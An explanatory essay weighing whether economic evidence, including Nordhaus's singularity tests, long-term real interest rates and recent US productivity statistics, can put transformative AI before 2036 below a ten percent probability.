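# Can macroeconomic evidence put transformative AI before 2036 below ten percent?

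## What is claimed about transformative AI before 2036, and on what economic evidence?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the course of human history at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Most forecasts of its arrival are based on the growth of computing power, the abilities of current systems and the opinions of AI researchers. A smaller literature uses economic evidence, on the reasoning that a change this large should show up in advance in national accounts, productivity figures or interest rates on loans lasting decades.

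The simplest version of the argument is that transformative AI is unlikely within ten years because, if it were that close, the economy or the financial markets would already show signs of it, and they do not. Most of the dispute is over the first premise, that an event with no close precedent would show up in the economy in advance. The second premise, that there are no such signs now, depends on current data, some of which changed in 2026.

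### Definitions by growth and by capability

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions of transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The broad one concerns impact, which it compares with that of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The detailed one mostly concerns capabilities, and AI could meet it in any of several ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. Or it could take the form of surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology powerful enough to drive the transition itself. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed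 definition would quite likely meet the broad one, but noted that neither strictly implies the other. His later *Are we trending toward transformative AI?*, on Cold Takes, concentrates on AI that could automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology.

Economists need a measurable benchmark for transformative AI, and the usual one is explosive growth, meaning growth in world output of at least 30 percent a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, compared this with the record since 1900, when the world economy grew by about 3 percent a year and so doubled every 20 to 30 years. At 30 percent it would double every two to three years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) tightens the definition by requiring output in a year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes an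 economy that lost half its output in a disaster and regained it the next year, even though it would have grown by 100 percent.

The benchmark varies somewhat between authors. Ajeya Cotra, in a draft report for Open Philanthropy, put it at growth of about 20 to 30 percent a year. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, distinguish "aligned" AI, which pushes world growth above 30 percent a year, from "unaligned" AI, whose goals conflict with human ones and which causes human extinction. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, mean AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, particularly through consumption or the risk of extinction. They set no growth rate, and their bar is much lower than a tenfold rise in growth.

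The two kinds of definition can be met at different times. A laboratory could build a system able to do most scientific work while factories, power stations and clinical trials still move at their old pace, and world output might grow by 4 percent that year. Chow and colleagues mention a definition by tasks in a footnote and treat the difference as unimportant for their purposes, because such a system would plausibly soon speed up growth. A lag of a few years between the capability and the growth matters little in a thirty-year forecast, but it could decide whether a nine-year forecast comes true, and economic evidence bears directly only on the growth.

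### Where 2036 and ten percent come from

The 2036 date and the ten percent threshold both come from Karnofsky's post of 6 May 2016. He put the probability of transformative AI within the next twenty years at ten percent or more, and called that view moderately robust. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would arrive at a probability of at least one percent. Open Philanthropy used the claim to help decide how much priority to give the risks of advanced AI.

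His grounds were informal. He cited a survey in which leading researchers gave the year by which they saw a ten percent chance of machines able to do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He distrusted such surveys because he suspected respondents answered without much thought. He put more weight on long discussions of recent technical progress with a few advisers, including Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, but conceded that a view based on undocumented conversations could not be very convincing to outsiders.

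Five years later, Karnofsky restated the forecast in *AI Timelines* with more supporting material, giving a more than 10 percent chance by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The approaches he drew on gave different probabilities for 2036. A survey of AI researchers implied about 20 percent, and a projection of when people could afford to train a model as large as a human brain gave more than 10 percent. A third method, which deliberately used only how long people had been trying to build such AI, how much they had invested and their lack of success so far, had a central estimate of 8 percent. Ten percent is therefore a round number near the bottom of a range of estimates, chosen because it was high enough to matter for grants.

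Open Philanthropy explained that the forecast concerns the development of the technology by 2036. An impact on the scale of the industrial revolution would then be more or less "locked in", but could come later. Open Philanthropy compared this to 1810, when the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may already have been close to inevitable, although most of them were still decades away. World growth of 3 percent in 2035 would therefore not by itself refute a forecast of this kind.

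In December 2026, a little over nine of the original twenty years remain. Suppose that someone in 2016 gave transformative AI a ten percent chance, spread that chance evenly over the period and has learned nothing since except that it has not happened. That person would now be at about five percent. AI has advanced far too much since 2016 for anyone to rely on elapsed time alone, but ten percent for the remaining nine years implies a higher chance per year than ten percent for the original twenty.

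### Three bodies of economic evidence

The national accounts, the official record of what a country produces, earns and invests, show how income divides between labour and capital. If a firm adds $100 of value, pays $60 to its workers and leaves $40 for the owners of its buildings, machines and software, its labour share is 60 percent and its capital share is 40 percent. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, the capital share should rise towards 100 percent and output should accelerate. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, tested expectations like these in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He asked whether the data pointed to an economic singularity, his name for a point after which computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply, and concluded that it was not near. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the best estimates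 for four of his six predictions had the wrong sign.

A lender who earns 5 percent in a year when prices rise by 3 percent can buy only about 2 percent more at the end of it. The 5 percent is the nominal interest rate and the 2 percent is the real rate. Nobody knows future inflation, so the real rate on a loan that still has years to run is the nominal rate minus the inflation people expect. That expectation is hard to estimate, but inflation-linked bonds avoid most of the difficulty because their payments rise with consumer prices. The American ones are Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, and the TIPS yield is the usual market measure of the real rate, although risk and thin trading can distort it a little.

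A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it to the end. It moves against the price. For a bond that makes a single payment after *h* years, the yield is

*y* = *P*^(−1/*h*) − 1,

where *P* is the price today of each dollar due at the end. If a dollar due in ten years costs 74.4 cents, the yield is 3 percent. If investors lose interest and the price drops to 67.6 cents, the yield is 4 percent, and whoever bought at the old price has lost about 9 percent. Anyone who foresees a rise in yields before other investors do can therefore make money by betting against bonds, which is one reason for taking bond prices seriously as forecasts.

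Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the interest rate argument in a post of January 2023. People who expect to become far richer soon, or to die, have little reason to save, so the prospect of transformative AI should push real interest rates up. The American 30-year real rate had ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, and they concluded that investors put a very low probability on transformative AI within ten years. Halperin took much the same view in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March 2026. The 30-year rate had by then reached 2.75 percent, which he considered high by recent standards but far below the level that a belief in 30 percent growth would produce.

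Rates then kept rising. In August, Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real borrowing costs in the large economies had climbed to levels not seen for over ten years, while governments and AI companies were selling more bonds. In September, Phillips (2026) pointed in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* to a measure on which expectations of stronger growth were the main driver. Real rates could fairly be called low when Chow and colleagues began. A defender of the argument now has to make the more quantitative claim that rates, though no longer low, remain far below what a serious chance of imminent transformative AI would require.

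Economists also disagree about which way rates should move. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) sympathetically summarises the argument that it will, then objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which AI that automates most human labour can leave rates lower. Andrews and Farboodi's finding that long-term yields fell around the release of new AI models has been interpreted in opposite ways. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) used an early version of the finding to answer "No". The July 2026 version, which covers more releases, suggests that investors may take the possibility seriously, since news about AI moves the prices of bonds not directly connected to AI.

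Productivity statistics are the most familiar evidence but the least specific, because they can move for reasons unrelated to technology. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains, and economists often use it as a rough gauge of technical progress. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives the example of tighter American immigration policy, which removed workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. This raised average productivity without making anyone more productive.

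In February 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, joked that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Fortune (2026) contrasted the remark with an article by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who thought a productivity take-off was now visible. Modest forecasts support Slok. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, cited in a separate Fortune (2026) article on his note, estimates that AI will raise annual total factor productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* accepts that measured productivity has risen but finds that the industries using AI most intensively have not had the largest gains. Storm (2026), in *Russell’s Teapot*, expects the aggregate effects to disappoint.

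This debate is mostly about whether today's AI is producing economic gains. Drawing a conclusion about transformative AI before 2036 requires a further assumption, that productivity data would show signs of it years in advance. Slok himself acknowledged that AI might take time to appear in the data.

### "Not before 2100", "not soon" and "below ten percent"

People who cite this evidence often move between claims of different strength. Nordhaus extended slow trends in a straight line and found that even those pointing toward a singularity would need about a century to reach it. He attached no probability to that figure, but readers sometimes take him to have shown that no singularity will come before 2100, which would be enough to dismiss 2036.

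Chow and colleagues made a claim about the next ten years but gave no probability. They wrote that one cannot infer exact odds from market prices, only that the market was assigning very low probability to the near term. They illustrated extremely short timelines with a 50 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2032. Interest rates that are clearly inconsistent with a 50 percent chance may still be consistent with one chance in eight. Their ten-year period, which began in January 2023, also ends three years before January 2036. Halperin's 2026 restatement covers almost the whole period to 2036, but he described it as ruling out the extreme scenario on a short horizon. He added that even 5 percent growth, astounding by recent standards, would be hard to detect from interest rates.

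Whether macroeconomic evidence can put the probability below ten percent depends on the starting estimate. Karnofsky's most austere method gives 8 percent, which is already below the threshold before any bond yields are considered. Starting instead from the 20 percent that he drew from the survey of AI researchers, the evidence would have to more than halve the probability. Chow and colleagues thought that their own evidence should "probably" move people towards later dates, but they presented it as one model among several and left open the possibility that rates were low in 2022 because bond investors were wrong about AI.

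## What did Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity measure, and what do they show now?

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, yet American productivity grew more slowly at the end of that period than in the middle of it. Nordhaus set out to explain this and to work out what would have to change for computing to transform growth. He circulated a draft in September 2015, revised it in January 2017 and published it in 2021. In the revision, he begins by observing that making almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information, and that people want food and housing as well as phones. Cheap computing can therefore speed up the whole economy only if producers can use it in place of other inputs, or if consumers buy it in place of other goods.

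### How growth can accelerate without faster innovation

In the model, firms make a single product from labour and information capital, such as computers and software. People consume part of the product and invest the rest in more capital. Output is

*Y* = *F*(*AK*, *L*),

where *K* is the quantity of capital, *L* is the quantity of labour and *A* is the efficiency of each unit of capital. Efficiency rises at a steady rate *h*. The product *AK* measures capital by the work it can do, so a firm that replaces its computers with the same number of machines twice as fast has doubled its *AK*. Workers do not become more efficient at all.

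The growth rate of output is then a weighted average:

*g*(*Y*) = α[*h* + *g*(*K*)] + (1 − α)*g*(*L*).

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by one percent. In competitive markets it equals capital's share of income. A 10 percent improvement in capital therefore adds 4 percentage points to growth if capital receives 40 percent of income, and 8 points if it receives 80 percent. This means steady innovation can produce accelerating growth as long as capital's share keeps rising.

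Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. Suppose the cost of using capital falls by 10 percent relative to wages. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms use about 12.5 percent more capital per worker, which more than makes up for the lower price, so capital's share of their costs rises. With an elasticity of 0.8, they use only about 8 percent more, and capital's share falls. With an elasticity of exactly one, the extra quantity offsets the lower price, and capital's share stays the same.

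These small differences lead to very different futures. With an elasticity of one, a capital share of 40 percent and a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10 percent a year produces growth of about 6.7 percent a year indefinitely. With an elasticity below one, capital's share shrinks towards zero and growth in output per person dies away, because the shortage of labour holds everything else back. With an elasticity above one, capital's share approaches 100 percent and output becomes almost proportional to effective capital. If people save a fraction *s* of output, and one ignores wear and tear, growth is then roughly

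*g*(*Y*) = *h* + *sY*/*K*.

Output per unit of capital, *Y*/*K*, grows at the rate *h*, so the economy's growth rate has no upper limit. By this stage, information capital is producing more information capital with hardly any labour.

Nordhaus thought this result surprising enough to check numerically. He held labour constant, let capital improve by 10 percent a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. The table shows the resulting path if capital initially earns 40 percent of income and is worth two and a half years' output, people save 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. The growth rates are instantaneous.

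| Year | Capital share (%) | Output growth (% a year) | Wage growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 5 | 4 |
| 20 | 55 | 9 | 8 |
| 40 | 74 | 19 | 15 |
| 50 | 83 | 29 | 23 |
| 60 | 92 | 50 | 40 |
| 70 | 98 | 100 | 80 |
| 80 | over 99 | 240 | 190 |

This is close to Nordhaus's run, in which growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years and wages are rising by 200 percent a year in year 80. Wages grow four fifths as fast as output throughout (one divided by 1.25), so workers become enormously richer while their share of national income falls toward zero.

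Growth in year 0 of the simulation is already about 5 percent, roughly twice the recent American rate, because the simulation treats all capital as if it improved as fast as computers. Most real capital is things like buildings and vehicles, which improve far more slowly. Nordhaus noted that the singularity comes much later if effective capital grows more slowly.

### The route through consumer spending

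Growth could also pick up because of changes in what people buy. Suppose there are two kinds of goods, information and handicrafts, and productivity rises quickly only in information. The economist William Baumol argued that spending in such an economy tends to shift towards the stagnant sector, whose goods become relatively expensive, and that this slows overall growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus called the reverse case, in which spending shifts towards the fast-improving goods, "growth euphoria".

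Which of them occurs depends on an elasticity of substitution again, this time between goods in consumers' budgets. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts grows at the rate

(σ − 1)(*h*₁ − *h*₂),

where σ is that elasticity and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the rates of productivity growth in information and handicrafts. With an elasticity of 1.25 and productivity growth of 10 percent and zero, the ratio rises by 2.5 percent a year. Nordhaus applied this to computers, which had about 2.0 percent of spending in 2000. The formula gives 2.6 percent a decade later, almost exactly what happened. At that pace computers would need about 155 years to take half of all spending.

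Even if people came to spend nearly everything on information goods, this would not produce a singularity, because consumption would grow only as fast as productivity in that sector, 10 percent a year in the example.

The evidence pointed slightly away from a singularity. Nordhaus compared price changes with spending changes in 89 categories of American consumption, using data that begin in 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. A group of six information categories, including internet services and telephones, did gain share as its prices fell, but he found no consistent sign of elastic demand within the group.

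### The six tests

The six tests come from the production side, where a true singularity is possible. Nordhaus dated the singularity to when growth passes 20 percent a year, which is lower than the usual 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. In his simulation, this happens at about the time that capital's share of income reaches 80 percent, and he used that share as the threshold when he projected trends forward. The 2017 revision has the same six tests as the 2021 article, in the same order.

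| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | American data | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above one | Non-farm business, 1948–2014, and earlier studies | Ambiguous | None |
| 2. Productivity growth | Accelerating | Total factor productivity, 1890–2014 | Negative | None |
| 3. Capital's share of income | Rising | National income, 1948–2015 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
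| 4. Capital-output ratio | Rising at an accelerating rate | Private capital since 1960 | Negative | None |
| 5. Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Private fixed assets, trend of 1960–2012 | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| 6. Productivity growth hidden by mismeasurement | Rising productivity outside the information industries | Industry accounts, 1987–2014 | Negative | None |

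The elasticity matters most and is also the hardest to measure. Earlier studies had produced figures from 0.7, for American manufacturing, to about 1.25. Nordhaus estimated 1.08 for 1948 to 2014, assuming that technology had favoured neither capital nor labour. When he allowed for a steady drift in favour of one of them, he got 0.66 from the same data. The estimates are hard to pin down because a rising capital share has two possible explanations. Firms may substitute capital for labour easily, or new technology may have made capital more useful at any given price. The capital share alone does not show which is right, and in the model the first leads to unlimited growth and the second to stagnation.

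The estimates for information capital alone were more favourable to a singularity. The elasticity for information-processing equipment was about 1.6 from 1929 to 2015. From 2000 to 2015, however, it was only 0.7, and the figure for computers was 0.6. Prices kept falling in those years, but firms did not buy enough extra equipment to maintain its share of the capital stock.

The productivity test was the clearest failure. Growth in total factor productivity peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus considered an acceleration in productivity the theory's most important implication, although he cautioned that productivity can accelerate for other reasons.

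Capital's share of income had risen by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that rate it would take 85 years to go from 40 to 80 percent, which is how Nordhaus arrived at 2100. He treated the rise as an upper bound for two reasons. His measure of capital's share counts everything that is not pay, including depreciation, mineral royalties and the income of the self-employed, and other economists had traced much of the increase to housing or measurement errors.

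The capital-output ratio is a doubtful test because in the model it can rise or fall, depending on how capital is measured. In the simulation above, when capital is measured by the work it can do, the ratio rises to 21 times its starting value by year 40 and levels off at about 98 times. When capital is measured at what it costs, it falls over the same 40 years from two and a half years' output to about one. Nordhaus used official figures that adjust for quality, so he was looking for the first pattern, but any improvement that statisticians miss pushes their ratio towards the second. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators that carries on three of the six tests, leaves this one out for a similar reason. An economy growing through automation would eventually get more output from each unit of capital, which would lower the ratio.

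Information capital's share of the capital stock was rising, mostly because of software, research and other intellectual property. The share of computers and related equipment had recently declined. Nordhaus took the 80 percent threshold for this test from a simulation in which all capital is information capital and the threshold applies to capital's share of income. He then applied it to information capital's share of the capital stock, which makes the projected date less reliable.

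Nordhaus's last test addressed an argument by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy most information technology, about 77 percent of it in 2002. If statisticians underestimated how fast this equipment was improving, the businesses that used it, such as airlines and steelmakers, would seem to get more and more output from the same inputs, and their measured productivity would accelerate. He found no general acceleration. Only makers of computers and electronics stood out, with productivity growth of 8 percent a year.

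That leaves technology bought by consumers, about 2.5 percent of GDP. Nordhaus supposed that statisticians understated its productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year, which he thought was surely too high. The 2017 revision gives the effect on aggregate productivity growth as 0.025 percentage points a year, but the correct product of the two numbers is 0.25. That is a quarter of the measured growth rate for 2000 to 2014, so mismeasurement could matter more than Nordhaus allowed, but the effect would still be far too small to turn ordinary growth into a singularity.

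### The tests repeated with data to 2026

Capital's share has moved the most since Nordhaus wrote. In September 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that American workers had received 52.8 percent of output in the second quarter, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. New national accounts at the end of that month revised the figures as far back as 2021. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 5 November, gives 53.0 percent for the third quarter and lists it as the new record low, so the 52.8 percent figure no longer stands. These numbers cover only non-farm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of GDP, although news reports often describe them as shares of the whole economy.

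A labour share of 53 percent leaves 47 percent for capital in Nordhaus's broad sense, 33 points short of his finishing line. His method gives very different dates depending on the trend one extends:

| Trend extended | Rise in capital's share (points a year) | Year it reaches 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's trend since 2000 | 0.47 | About 2097 |
| First quarter of 2000 to third quarter of 2026 | 0.41 | About 2107 |
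| Year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.4 | After 2110 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 0.9 | About 2065 |

The long trend uses the labour share of 63.9 percent that Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives for early 2000. The one-year trends come from FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series, in which the labour share fell by 0.7 percent over the year to the end of 2025 and by 1.6 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Three quarters of new data moved the one-year trend's date by almost half a century, so no single date in the table deserves much weight. Still, all the dates are far beyond 2036. Capital's share would have to rise by about 3.6 points a year to reach 80 percent by the start of 2036, four times as fast as it rose over the past year.

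It is also unclear how much of the recent rise is due to AI. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global in June, attributed the falling labour share at least partly to AI adoption. GDN Online listed older causes of the decades-long decline, including weaker trade unions and globalisation. Official figures for the past year show that hourly pay rose by 4.5 percent and output per hour by 2.1 percent, so the labour cost of each unit of output rose by 2.4 percent. The labour share still fell by 1.6 percent, which means that businesses must have raised their prices by about 4 percent. They kept more of each dollar of sales, but total hours worked rose by 0.2 percent, so they were not using less labour overall. The energy shock of 2026 may explain some of the price increase.

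The longer decline does not fit Nordhaus's mechanism well either. In his model, capital's share of income rises because effective capital keeps getting cheaper. The 2015 draft tested whether the prices of capital goods were falling faster, and found that they were falling slowly, except for computers. Casey and Horii (2023), in *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem*, used a growth model with three inputs and found that changes in investment prices could account for the movements of the American labour share between 1960 and 2000, but not for its fall since then. Much of the rise in capital's share that Nordhaus counted as a positive result may therefore have come from something other than cheaper capital.

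The Stanford lab rates twelve indicators by how strongly they point to an economic transformation. Its update of 1 July 2026 found strong evidence in two of them (capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business capital), mild evidence in four and no clear evidence in six. Information-processing equipment received a mild rating. Its share of all business equipment fell after the early 2000s, as Nordhaus had noticed, but has now returned to its old level, which is the main change in his fifth test. The share may well keep rising, because it measures the whole stock of equipment and so responds slowly to new purchases. Those purchases may also continue, since Phillips took the orders for capital goods in August 2026 as a sign that the AI building boom was continuing.

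A series can earn the lab's top rating, "strong evidence," by rising steadily since 2010 without speeding up. The lab fits a straight trend to each series up to 2019, then holds the trend flat at its 2010 level and simulates how far ordinary fluctuations could carry the series from there. A reading higher than 95 percent of the simulated values counts as strong evidence. The lab chose this rule deliberately because it considers a persistent trend informative, and it describes both top-rated series as continuing their historical upward trends. Both series would probably look much the same if AI remained an ordinary technology.

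Output and productivity, which would have to move in any growth explosion, stayed within their usual range, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. In an earlier edition of the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell remarked that macroeconomic data still showed little sign of a rapid wave of automation. Only the rating for real interest rates changed between the two editions, from neutral to mild.

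Nordhaus's results have changed little with about eleven more years of data. The two tests that were positive are now somewhat more so. Productivity growth is higher than in the 2010s but shows nothing like the acceleration he was looking for.

### What the failed tests can rule out

The spreadsheets that Nordhaus deposited with the original article date from 2014 to 2019, and most of the series in them end by 2015, before large language models existed. The newer figures cover the years in which AI came into wide use, and the overall result has barely changed, so the article's age is not much of an objection to it.

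The straight-line projections are a more serious problem because they fail if the model's parameters change, and advanced AI would change them. Someone who knew that the economy would follow this model with these parameters could extend the trend with some confidence, since capital's share in the simulation rises almost linearly, by 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points a year for the first 50 years.

Nordhaus argued that a singularity would differ from steam or electricity because machines with human-level intelligence could replace workers entirely, whereas earlier machines multiplied what workers could do. Output per pilot doubles when an airliner needs one pilot instead of two, and becomes infinite when it needs none. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in 1990 describes how well a firm could replace clerks with the computers of the time. It is very weak evidence of how well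 the firm could replace them with software able to do everything a clerk does. Nordhaus acknowledged that there is no reason for the elasticity to stay constant, but his projections assume that past trends continue.

The tests also leave out other ways growth could explode. Nordhaus set aside models in which growth accelerates because the economy gets better at producing ideas, partly because productivity had not accelerated and partly because these models assume research does not run into diminishing returns. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, takes this possibility more seriously. For most of the last 10,000 years, higher output supported a larger population, which then produced more output and more ideas, and growth sped up. The process stopped when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restart it by providing a substitute for workers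 that investment can produce in any quantity. This account does not require capital's share to rise gradually for decades beforehand.

Robin Hanson, the economist who writes Overcoming Bias, reviewed the 2015 draft and counted four failures among the six predictions. He considered the elasticity a further failure because the best estimates were below one. (By 2017 Nordhaus had added the elasticity to his tests and judged it impossible to distinguish from one.) Hanson also called the model a good standard for later efforts, though far from the only possible one, and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model of a singularity that fits the data better.

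That challenge is a fair reply to people who dismiss the tests for refuting only one model. Anyone can protect a forecast by appealing to a different model without writing it down or saying what it predicts for productivity, capital's share and investment in the years before growth takes off. Nordhaus set out his model and its predictions in advance, and he used public data that others can update. In the introduction to the published article, he called his conclusion "tentative" and presented the tests as a source of early warnings, which is a more careful claim than many people who cite him make.

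Nordhaus also deserves some credit for insisting that technologies be measured by their economic value. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* names the inventor Ray Kurzweil as the first public intellectual of his generation to argue that AI and information technology would radically increase economic activity. Forecasts in this tradition rely heavily on exponential progress in computing. Nordhaus showed that more than seventy years of such progress had not accelerated aggregate productivity, because computers made up a small part of what the economy uses and buys. Anyone who predicts economic growth by extrapolating from computing power has to explain why the next decade will differ.

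Nordhaus's tests show that the United States is plainly not on a path like the one he simulated that reaches explosive growth by 2036. In the simulation, growth passes 30 percent a year in about year 51. Nine years earlier, the economy is already growing by about 20 percent a year and capital takes three quarters of all income. In the third quarter of 2026, American non-farm output was 2.3 percent higher than a year before, and capital's share was 47 percent. Different starting values would not change the conclusion, because a gradual process must already be far advanced nine years before it produces explosive growth.

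The tests might not give advance warning of an abrupt transition. If AI systems became able to replace most workers in, say, 2032, the elasticity would jump then, and the accounts for 2026 could look exactly as they do. Nordhaus expected the displacement of labour to "flash warning signals" in time for people to prepare, but that depends on the displacement being slow. The tests are therefore strong evidence against forecasts that rely on a long, visible build-up, but only weak evidence against forecasts of a late, sudden change, which growth models treat in more detail.

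A narrower indicator might give more warning of an abrupt transition than the national totals. The Stanford lab traces payments through every supplier to estimate the share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital. If that share reached 100 percent, machines would be making machines with no paid human labour anywhere in the supply chain, which is the loop that drives Nordhaus's model. The share could rise in one industry well before that industry was large enough to affect GDP. As of July 2026, the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly.

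## What do productivity statistics show of AI so far?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts growth in American output per hour at 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, all faster than the 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reported on 8 December that the bureau had raised its estimate for the latest quarter from an annual rate of 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent. Quarterly rates vary widely, and output per hour rose 2.4 percent over the full year to that quarter.

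Anyone who argues that productivity is stagnant is therefore using old figures. A better argument is that the rise in productivity is ordinary.

### The recent figures beside earlier decades

| Period | Growth in US output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1973–1995 | about 1.4 |
| 1995–2004 | nearly 3.0 |
| 2005–2018 | about 1.4 |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.2 |
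| 2025 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

The figure for the computer and internet boom of 1995 to 2004 comes from Syverson (2026), an August review of the evidence on AI and productivity by a University of Chicago economist. The first row averages the sub-periods in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*, and the third averages the yearly rates in the bureau's *Labor productivity growth*. Both are older releases, and later revisions may have changed the figures by about a tenth of a percentage point.

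Since late 2019, productivity growth has returned to its average since 1947 after an unusually slow decade, but it remains well below its rate during the internet boom. Syverson calculates that if this 0.7-point increase in annual growth lasted for a decade, GDP per person would end up 7 percent higher than otherwise.

Estimates of recent productivity growth depend on the starting date. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) puts growth in the business sector at 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. That period begins just after a year in which output per hour fell by 1.5 percent, so some of the growth is recovery. Syverson thinks productivity rose and fell during the pandemic mostly because of changes in which workers were employed and how hard businesses were running, and that this had little to do with what the economy was able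 to produce.

Total factor productivity has risen less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) shows growth slowing to 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. The bureau has since raised the 2025 figure to 0.9 percent. Growth averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6 percent from 2007 to 2019 and 1.3 percent from 2000 to 2007.

All these numbers are provisional. During 2026, the bureau has raised its estimate for 2024 from 2.8 to 3.2 percent, partly because it found that people had worked fewer hours than it first thought. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) puts the current trend at about 2.5 percent but raises the possibility that official hours miss some immigrant workers, which would make productivity look higher than it is.

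Productivity has risen less in other rich countries. Output per hour in the euro area and in Britain grew by less than 1 percent a year on average from the 2008 financial crisis to 2024. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) found that American productivity grew as fast as, or faster than, that of most other advanced economies. European businesses can buy the same AI models, so either they have been slower to use them or much of the American rise is due to something specific to the United States.

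### The shares of AI use, investment and the business cycle

Timing is the simplest evidence against AI as the original cause. Syverson dates the faster trend from mid-2022, months before ChatGPT's release, when spending on AI was still small relative to the economy. The pandemic had also led to a burst of new businesses and job changes, which fits the timing better. He allows that AI may be contributing now, and thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the speedup lasts.

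The official accounts give a rough breakdown of the acceleration. Annual growth in output per hour was 0.7 percentage points higher in 2019–25 than in 2007–19. Faster growth in total factor productivity accounts for 0.4 of those points. Growth in capital per hour worked rose from 1.8 to 2.2 percent a year, and since capital receives about 40 percent of income, this adds a little under 0.2 points. The rest is rounding and small changes in the skills of the workforce. Investment in AI can explain only part of capital's contribution, which covers every kind of capital.

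The AI building boom is hard to find in these accounts up to 2024, the last year for which the bureau has detailed data. Computers, communications equipment and similar hardware added 0.3 percentage points to capital growth that year, less than in 2019, and their contribution had fallen for two years in a row. Research and software added much more. The largest spending on data centres came later. *Total Factor Productivity*, a quarterly series from the San Francisco Fed, shows capital growing at an annual rate of 3.2 percent by the second quarter of 2026, up from 2.9 percent the previous autumn.

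That series also adjusts for the business cycle. When demand is strong, firms run their machines for longer and get more from each hour of work, which raises measured productivity even if technology hasn't improved. Total factor productivity grew by 1.1 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. After the bank's economists removed the effect of firms using their existing capacity more intensively, the result was a decline of about 0.4 percent. The business cycle would then account for more than all of that year's gain. But a single year of this series is noisy, and these estimates came before the September revision to the national accounts, which raised second-quarter growth in output per hour from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

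*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, a San Francisco Fed study of May 2026, used a statistical model that sorts the past 70 years into periods of high and low productivity growth. It estimated a 57 percent chance that the economy was in a high-growth period at the end of 2025 based on output per hour, but only a 21 percent chance based on total factor productivity adjusted for the business cycle. The gap suggests that workers have been producing more mainly because they have more equipment and software. The results were similarly mixed for 1996 and 1997 when the bank's economists withheld all later data, even though a boom was already under way. "High growth" here means something like the late 1990s, so even if the economy is in such a period, output per hour would be growing by about 3 percent a year.

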